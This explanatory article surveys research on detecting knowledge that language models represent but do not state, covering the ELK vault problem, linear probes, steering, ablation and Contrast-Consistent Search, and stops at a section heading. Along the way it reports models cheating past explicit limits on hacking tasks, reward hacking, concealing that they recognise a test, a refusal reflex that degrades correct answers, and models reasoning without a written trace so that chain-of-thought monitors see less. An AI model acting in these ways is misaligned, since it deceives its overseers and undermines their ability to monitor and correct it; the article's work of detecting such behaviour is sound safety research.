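# Detecting Misaligned Knowledge That Language Models Hold but Do Not Express

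## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

Latent knowledge is information that a language model represents and can use but does not state in its output. A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, and users normally see only this text. To produce it, the model computes many numbers, which can encode facts and judgements that the text leaves out. Safety researchers care most about misaligned knowledge, which is latent knowledge that bears on the model acting against the intentions of its developers or users, such as an undisclosed aim that the model pursues.

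Output alone can be a poor guide to what a model has learned. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. A model trained to imitate people may copy their errors, and one trained to write what people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues proposed looking for the knowledge inside the model instead. Methods that do this are called white-box methods, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs.

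### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand entries long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

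Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens: for each token, it calculates how relevant each earlier token is and copies across a weighted mixture of their contents. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then works on each token separately, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen there. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Both add to it, and this running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

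$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and the terms in the bracket are what the two parts of layer $k$ contributed.

The residual stream is a sum, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A researcher can therefore look for a fact in the stream at a middle layer. Because each pass through the model produces a single token, much of what the stream holds at any moment never appears in the output.

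Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is part of the output too, and it can be just as incomplete as the answer. Researchers call information unverbalized when a model represents it in its activations but leaves it out of both the answer and the chain of thought.

### Decodable, used, believed and stated

When someone says that a model "knows" a fact, they may mean that a researcher can decode the fact from the activations, that the model uses it, that the model believes it, or that the model says it. People often conflate these claims, but each can be true without the next.

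Suppose a chatbot on a used-car site has a car's service file in its context, and the file records a crash repair. A buyer asks for the price in euros. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, might detect with high accuracy that the file mentions a crash. The crash is then decodable, but the model does not use it to convert the price and would give the same answer without it.

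The buyer then asks for a comic sketch about a salesman who has never opened the file and assures everyone that the car is undamaged. To write his lines, the model has to keep track of what the salesman thinks. Its activations represent "no crash", and that representation shapes the text. But the model uses the idea that the car is undamaged without believing it, since it would still report the crash outside the sketch.

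Finally, the site's owner tells the chatbot not to mention repairs, and the buyer asks whether the car has ever crashed. The chatbot replies that the file shows regular servicing. When the owner asks what the car is worth, the chatbot subtracts a sensible amount for crash damage. By any ordinary standard, the model believes that the car crashed, but it does not tell the buyer.

Of the three gaps, the one between what a probe can decode and what the model uses is the best documented. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can fit a coincidence in its training examples. The usual remedy is to intervene. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a practical survey, recommends following a probe with a causal test, because even an accurate probe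 does not show whether the model needs the information. Researchers ran such a test on Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. They used probes to find its representation of the board and then edited that representation, and the predicted move changed as they expected. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) presents this experiment as evidence that the probes had decoded something the model relied on.

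Intervening on a model's activations can show that the model uses a piece of information, but not that it believes it. If a model is writing a sketch about a salesman, changing its representation of what the salesman thinks would change the sketch, even though the belief is the salesman's. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that methods that search activations for a model's knowledge may find the simulated knowledge of a character the model is playing.

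Whether a model has beliefs at all is a matter of dispute. Some philosophers identify a belief with an internal representation, others with a pattern of behaviour, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, try to avoid taking sides. They treat a system's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings, which assigns probabilities to things that the system cannot observe directly. An answer is then truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one that the system's own model makes most probable. In symbols, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest when

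$$\Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y=y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every alternative } \hat{y},$$

where the subscript $A$ marks the system's own probabilities and not the true ones.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen for offside calls. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time but wrong on this call, a referee who repeats it is honest but mistaken, and nobody in that position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but suspects them of taking bribes, so he ignores them and disallows a good goal. He is also honest but mistaken, in his case because his model of the world is bad. Proving that a system concealed something therefore requires showing that its own best guess differed from what it said; showing that its statement was false is not enough.

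### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the obvious way to find out what a model believes, training it to answer questions honestly, may fail. Most later work on the subject starts from this Alignment Research Center report, usually called the ELK report.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault with a diamond inside, a camera, and a lot of machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to a human judge.

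Some of those sequences will protect the diamond, but others might let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a picture of a diamond on its pedestal. The judge cannot tell these outcomes apart. The predictor could hardly have forecast the fake picture correctly without representing the tampering. In the terms above, the predictor uses the fact that the camera image is fake, but nobody has asked it to report this.

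Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it still answers correctly in situations they cannot follow. This training could produce two quite different reporters.

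One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, for instance, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and outputs "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The other is the human simulator, which ignores most of what the predictor has computed and uses only the footage and the actions to calculate what a person who saw them would conclude.

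In the simple situations a person reaches the right conclusion, so both reporters always answer correctly. Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels, and on these data the two reporters have the same loss. They differ only when the camera deceives people, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. More labels of the same kind do not help, because each label records what a person concluded. If the labellers make a mistake that a model could learn to predict, only the human simulator copies it, so training favours the human simulator.

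The report leaves open which reporter training would produce. There is some reason for optimism, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and translating that may be the easiest way to answer. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method if they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. Contestants in a later prize competition suggested ways around the difficulty. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal, which was to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. If two worlds produce identical footage but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, the human simulator must give the same answer in both.

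Friedl and colleagues have since proved a theorem that formalizes this worry. It assumes that the people giving feedback make no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, and that the training method does not favor any one system over others that perform equally well on the training data. Under these assumptions, the method may produce a system that simulates its evaluators, no matter how much correct feedback they give. Friedl and colleagues give a more everyday example than the vault, in which a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of them accurate. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict work equally well until the model meets code whose flaws the engineer would miss.

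The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such training can go wrong, but not how often, and it covers only feedback based on behaviour. It does not cover methods that could look inside a system and tell a translator from a simulator, though Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability tools for further work. Their proof also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. A real model may divide it differently, which could make even an honest answer hard to define.

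### Kinds of misaligned knowledge

In the vault example, a system holds a truth that it does not report. Researchers have looked for several other kinds of misaligned knowledge in language models, and a model can omit any of them for innocent reasons.

| Kind | What the model represents | If it were ignorance | If it were honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truth withheld | The right answer to the question | The model has no answer and guesses | The model takes a wrong answer for the right one and gives it |
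| A planted secret | A fact that researchers trained it to hold and keep back | The training did not take | The model misremembers the fact and states its version |
| A hidden aim | A goal that it pursues without disclosing | Bad behaviour comes from habit, with no goal behind it | The model misreads what the user wants and openly pursues that |
| A recognised test | That the situation is an evaluation | The test passes for ordinary use | The model mistakes ordinary use for a test and says so |
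| Awareness of disapproval | That developers or users would object to an act | The model has no idea that a rule forbids it | The model knows the rule and thinks the act complies |

Planted secrets and many hidden aims come from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can measure how well detection methods find it. The remaining kinds also occur in models that were not trained for this purpose. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

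Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a small experiment in *Circuits Updates* in which a model withheld answers it knew. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got every one right. When they added a sentence implying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, although the questions were no harder. Tracing the computation, they found that signs of harm combined with an internal feature for refusal to keep the model's attention off the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature brought accuracy back up to 93%.

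The model's behavior seems best described as a refusal reflex triggered by questions that leave no room for refusal. Ignorance cannot explain its chance-level score, since the intervention supplied no facts. A plan to mislead also seems unlikely, because a model deliberately giving wrong answers to two-option questions should score close to zero. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

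It is harder to establish that a model knows its behavior would be disapproved of. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sets models hacking tasks with explicit limits on what they may do, and counts going outside those limits as cheating. It did not prompt any of the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that some models considered in writing whether a step would count as cheating and then took it. Those runs are about the clearest evidence of awareness available. But the chain of thought often contained no mention of cheating, and when AISI asked the models afterwards, they called the act wrong less than half the time. That silence is equally consistent with a model that knew and didn't say so and one that never noticed the rule.

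Activations might separate the two. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. "Know" is a strong word for this, because a probe could pick up the unusual actions themselves even if the activations contained nothing about whether anyone would object to them.

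### Why written reasoning reveals less than it did

For some years, overseers had an easier option than reading activations. Models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a second model could read that reasoning and alert the overseers. How well this works depends on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

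In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests of new models before their release found a weakening in several of the properties that monitorability depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the decline has been faster than they anticipated.

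In one of the tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). No model that AISI had previously tested could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and solving contest problems this way does not show that a model is plotting or hiding anything. It does show that, for problems of this kind, a model can carry out a long piece of reasoning without leaving a written trace, which was previously assumed to be impossible.

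A model might also write down its reasoning selectively. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models had reassuringly little ability to do this. When told what to include in their chain of thought or leave out, they often wrote there that they were failing to comply, and continued to fail. By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, as can training on text written by other models. Models that start out better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

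*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its plans towards work that can help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalizing its reasoning, and concludes that monitoring a model's activations directly has become more urgent. An interpretability team would be expected to hold this view, but evidence from AISI and OpenAI also supports it.

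## How a concept direction is found and what it shows

Most methods for reading a model's activations assume that the model represents a concept as a direction. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a concept direction is a vector in that space. The further an activation lies along the vector, the more the concept is present. If there is one for "this text is in French", the activations of French text lie further along it than those of English text. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent high-level concepts in this way.

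Researchers mean different things by the claim that language models represent concepts linearly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three meanings. The first is that the same change in a concept gives parallel vectors between words, so the vector from "king" to "queen" should be parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues proved that the three are connected, but only for the final layer.

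It is also unclear how many concepts the hypothesis covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong version, in which models represent every concept they use as a direction, and a weak version, in which they represent some concepts this way. The strong version is false, since some models place the days of the week on a circle, for example. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, but it is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers.

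Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and data each time they make the claim. Othello-GPT, the board-game model mentioned earlier, shows why. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether it held "my" piece or "yours" reached 99% in the fourth of the model's seven layers. The model represented the board linearly, but to find this, researchers had to label the pieces relative to the player to move.

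*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that learning to predict the next token produces concept directions in a simplified mathematical model of language. Directions appear less consistently in real models. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which relations common in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, had a linear form, while rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives, did not.

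### Two recipes for a direction

To find a direction, researchers collect activations from examples that have the concept (class A) and examples that lack it (class B). The simplest recipe subtracts the average of one class from the average of the other:

$$v = \mu_A - \mu_B, \qquad s(h) = v \cdot h, \qquad t = v \cdot \frac{\mu_A + \mu_B}{2}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the mean activations and $h$ is a new activation. The score $s(h)$ is a dot product, computed by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The threshold $t$ is the score of the point halfway between the means, and any activation that scores above $t$ goes into class A.

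The other standard recipe is to train a logistic-regression probe, which outputs a probability:

$$p(A \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With $y_i = 1$ for class A and $0$ for class B, this means minimising

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big].$$

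The concept direction is then $w$.

A two-dimensional example shows how the recipes differ. Suppose class A consists of (3,1) and (5,1), and class B of (1,1) and (1,3). The means are (4,1) and (1,2), so the difference-of-means direction is (3,−1). The midpoint of the means is (2.5,1.5), which has a score of 3 × 2.5 − 1.5 = 6 along this direction. A new point at (3,2) has a score of 3 × 3 − 2 = 7, which is above 6, so it goes into class A.

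A logistic probe trained on the same four points finds a different direction. Because a straight line can separate these classes perfectly, training without a penalty on large weights gradually turns the probe towards the line that leaves the widest gap. That is the vertical line at 2 on the first axis, so $w$ points along (1,0) and the second coordinate has no effect. The two methods agree about (3,2) but not about (3,4), which scores 5 on the difference of means and is classed as B, while the logistic probe puts it in A. The difference of means gives weight to everything that differs on average between the classes, while the logistic probe gives weight to whatever best separates these particular examples. Neither method guarantees that the difference it finds is the concept the researcher had in mind.

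Comparing two directions by the angle between them is also less informative than it looks. Park and colleagues point out that the final probabilities depend only on dot products between a vector for the context, $\lambda$, and a vector for each possible next word, $\gamma$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(M^{-\top}\lambda) \cdot (M\gamma) = \lambda \cdot \gamma,$$

so a model with all its vectors transformed in this way would produce exactly the same text, although the angles between its concept directions would be different. Training therefore does not settle which angles are the meaningful ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

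### Choosing the layer, the token and the threshold

A researcher has to choose which tokens and layers a probe reads. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used the last token to tell true answers from false ones, because by then the model has processed the whole answer. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part, using four fifths of the examples and testing on the rest. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best one, in the 14th layer of the model LLaMA-7B, was right 83.3% of the time. Some of that score is luck, because the probe was the best of about a thousand, one for each head in the model. A fair estimate requires testing it on examples that weren't used to choose it.

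*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares using the last token with taking the average or the maximum across all the tokens. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect knowing falsehoods. They add a question to the end of the conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and subtract one probe score from the other. This subtraction cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

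The middle layers of a model usually work best for finding a concept direction. In one 28-layer model that Lee and colleagues discuss, probes for traits such as refusal and flattery were most accurate at layer 15. This fits poorly with the theory, which mostly concerns the final layer, and nobody has yet explained it.

The threshold sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. The midpoint is a reasonable default, but a monitor that checks millions of messages needs a much stricter threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. If two new members of class A score 7 and 4, and two of class B score 5 and 1, the A scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. In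 this example, a detector with a threshold of 6 catches one A and raises no false alarms, while one with a threshold of 3 catches both but also flags a B.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. When it allowed false alarms on 1%, the probe caught only 18.9%. The agents were Google's Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed the transcripts. The result is therefore useful for auditing transcripts, but it is not evidence that Gemini held knowledge it did not express.

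### Control tasks and confounded labels

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task without much help from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and trained probes to predict those tags. Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them correctly only by memorising which word has which tag.

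Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26. A probe with one extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but linear probes were more selective on the second, so checking selectivity can change which layer looks better.

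Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, but neither they nor tests on new examples from the same source show whether the labels track the right concept. Park and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the French texts are mostly about men. A probe trained on it to detect French could partly learn to detect texts about men, and it would still do well on more data of the same kind. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifiers with high accuracy often relied heavily on properties that merely accompany the concept.

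Lie detectors have the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested several published probes on data designed to separate truth from other properties. The results suggest that some probes were partly tracking whether the model was complying with its instructions. Adding training examples in which truth and instructions conflict produced a probe that avoided this error. The new probe scored perfectly on the three datasets that test for confounds, but this is not very surprising because its training data was built to remove those same confounds.

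The best remedy is to break the link in the training data, but this only works for confounds that someone has thought of. In many of Hollinsworth and colleagues' examples, a true or false answer is followed by a question about whether it was accurate and a reply of "Yes" or "No". All four combinations appear, so "Yes" is a lie in some examples and honest in others, and the probe can't separate the two by the word alone. The researchers also balance the classes and control for conversation length and the number of messages.

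Whitening takes less work and can also help. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two entries are correlated. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports substantial gains from whitening before training. But if a confound accompanies the concept in every example, rescaling cannot separate them.

### Steering and ablation

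Even a probe with clean labels and good selectivity may be detecting something that the model does not use. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, prove a version of this for networks made of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. Such a network can treat two kinds of input differently only if a straight boundary separates their activations at some layer. But this separation does not guarantee different treatment, because a later layer can map both kinds to the same output.

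Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, the rest of the network computes only $x + 3y$ from each point $(x, y)$. The mean of class A gives 4 + 3 = 7, and the mean of class B gives 1 + 6 = 7. Moving any point along the probe's direction, (3, −1), changes the result by 3 − 3 = 0, so the direction has no effect on the output even though the probe classifies all four training points correctly.

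Steering tests for such an effect. A researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running and looks at what happens to the text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Li and colleagues measure it in standard deviations, so that a given value means a similar push at every head.

Mikhail Belkin and Adit Radhakrishnan led a team whose work appeared in *Science* in February 2026. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that the team found and steered 512 concepts in openly available models, using fewer than 500 training samples for each. When asked whether Newton was born in America, a Llama model normally answered that Isaac Newton was born in Lincolnshire. When the team added a vector for the American football player Cam Newton, the model answered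 that he was born in Atlanta. A vector found by linear regression was less precise and led the model to describe a Newton who invented baseball in 1876.

A change like this is good evidence that the vector can influence the output, but weaker evidence that the model uses the same direction without intervention. Adding a large multiple of the vector can move activations to values that ordinary text never produces. Testing smaller multiples, and random vectors of the same length, helps to rule out this explanation.

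A direction that detects a concept can often steer a model's output too, and Belkin and colleagues regard the reason as an open question. For example, the direction that separates English from Chinese can often turn one into the other, although the ease of telling them apart gives no reason to expect this. The method for finding the direction also matters. When Belkin and colleagues steered models to translate Python code into JavaScript, directions from regression on labelled examples worked better than those from the difference of means.

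A model may still use a direction even if steering along it has no effect. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the irrelevant subject of body positions while it answered a mathematics question. The model sometimes corrected itself and returned to the question while the steering was still on. The researchers did not test whether it also resists steering towards harmful content.

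Ablation removes the direction instead of adding more of it:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

If ablating a direction removes a behaviour but leaves the model's other abilities intact, the behaviour probably depended on something along that direction. In the example, ablating (3,−1) moves the point (3,2) to (0.9,2.7) and gives every point a score of zero. Zero is well below the threshold of 6, so the ablation in effect pushes every point towards class B. Setting every score to the average instead of zero avoids this.

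A bigger difficulty is that the information may survive the ablation. Afterwards, all four training points lie on a line through the origin, at (0.6,1.8) and (0.8,2.4) for class A and (0.4,1.2) and (1,3) for class B. No single cut-off along the line separates the classes, but both class A points lie between the class B points, so a nonlinear rule can still find them. A language model has nonlinear parts that could do the same. It may also store a concept along several directions. When Li and colleagues trained a second probe at right angles to their first, it still did better than chance.

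*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) removes a whole subspace, with one dimension fewer than the number of values the concept can take, and measures how much information about the concept is left. A behaviour can survive ablation because it doesn't depend on the concept or because the concept is still there, and this measurement helps tell the two apart.

### Combining several layers

If a concept is spread across layers, a probe on any one of them will miss part of it. The method that Belkin, Radhakrishnan and colleagues developed first trains a nonlinear predictor, called a recursive feature machine (RFM), on the activations at each layer. An RFM predicts the label of a new activation from the labels of similar ones. It then works out which changes to an activation affect its prediction most, gives those more weight in judging similarity, and repeats the process. For a predictor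 $f$ and training activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, it does this with the matrix

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}.$$

The leading eigenvectors of $G$ are the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive, and the first is used as the concept vector for steering. For detection, the method scores each layer's activation along a few of these directions and trains a second predictor on the scores from all layers. The directions are ordinary vectors, although the method finds them nonlinearly.

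The team tested detectors on harmful requests to agents (AgentHarm), toxic chat messages (ToxicChat) and untruthful answers (TruthGen). The table gives the best F1 score for each type of detector. F1 combines the share of positive cases that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test and model | Linear, one layer | Linear, all layers | RFM, all layers |
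|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, Llama 8B | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| AgentHarm, Llama 70B | 0.731 | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| AgentHarm, Gemma 9B | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
| ToxicChat, Llama 8B | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.722 |
| ToxicChat, Llama 70B | 0.734 | 0.754 | 0.751 |
| ToxicChat, Gemma 9B | 0.676 | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| TruthGen, Llama 8B | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.890 |
| TruthGen, Llama 70B | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.905 |
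| TruthGen, Gemma 9B | 0.871 | 0.885 | 0.888 |

The full method beats single-layer linear probes in eight of the nine rows, by as much as 0.116 on AgentHarm. Much of the gain comes from combining layers, which helps even when every predictor is linear. Nonlinear predictors add a little more on AgentHarm, but on ToxicChat they help only the smallest Llama model. On TruthGen, neither combining layers nor using nonlinear predictors makes much difference.

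Later detectors combine readings from several layers, some with linear probes and others with more flexible models. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* uses a linear probe for nearly every layer and trains a logistic regression on the probes' scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% through the model. Their simplest version averages a linear probe from each layer, leaving out any that fit the training data badly. Their most powerful version is a small transformer that combines activations across both tokens and layers. A detector this flexible can learn much more of the task by itself, so its success is weaker evidence about what the language model represents. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a working alarm.

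## Whether there is a direction for truth

If a model has a concept direction for truth, a researcher can compare the model's output about a statement with its internal representation of whether that statement is true. But both methods for finding a direction need labelled examples, and nobody can supply reliable labels in cases like the vault, where the camera footage is misleading. Burns and colleagues therefore developed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

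### Contrast-Consistent Search

CCS first turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records an activation for each, $\phi(x^+)$ for the "Yes" text and $\phi(x^-)$ for the "No" text.

The two activations differ in two obvious ways: one text is true and the other false, and one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The difference in wording would swamp the search, so the next step removes it. From every "Yes" activation CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation, $\mu^+$, and from every "No" activation the average "No" activation, $\mu^-$:

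$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-.$$

A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = \big[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

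The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to both answers every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Suppose the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas assigning 0.5 to both would give a loss of 0.25. To answer a question after training, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which here gives 0.85 for "Yes".

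The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result, so no score could fall below 50%.

The tests of CCS covered six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive and choosing the sensible ending to a story. The baseline was the zero-shot answer, the one to which the model assigned the higher probability without worked examples. One model's training had included most of the datasets. Across the other five, zero-shot answers were right 62.8% of the time, and shifting the cut-off so that each answer came up equally often raised this to 67.2%. CCS reached 71.2%, 4 points above the stronger baseline, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

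A second test was closer to the problem of latent knowledge. Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping that the model would imitate the errors while still representing the right answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have held knowledge that it did not state, or the unfamiliar format may have confused it without giving it any reason to imitate errors. Burns and colleagues raise this doubt in a footnote, which reports that models behaved much the same when the added answers were correct. They also did not have an actively lying model to test.

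### Other features that satisfy the same constraints

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent across a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question will do. Take the property of mentioning an animal, and let $h$ be 1 for questions that mention one and 0 for the rest. Now define a probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss is

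$$\big[\,h - (1 - (1 - h))\,\big]^2 + \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0 + 0,$$

because the first bracket cancels and either $h$ or $1-h$ is always zero. No probe can do better, yet this one answers "yes" to every question about an animal and "no" to every other question.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find one or that a linear probe could express it. In practice, what CCS finds depends on what stands out in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that normalising removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that CCS implicitly relies on truth being the next most prominent.

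Farquhar and colleagues tested that assumption on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. They added a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, introduced as an expert whom everyone copies. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at classifying the reviews. In a cruder version, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of the CCS probes perfectly distinguished prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

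Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the first experiment might only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the last word of the text, rather than what Alice believed. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. In it, Alice sorts texts by topic and always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt does not state her opinion of the final text. For texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

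The logical constraints also seem to contribute little to CCS's accuracy. One of those simpler methods takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It does not use consistency, but in Burns and colleagues' own tests it scored 70.1%, about one point less than CCS. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the contrast pairs, which remain useful when labels are available.

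### Learning the direction from labelled statements

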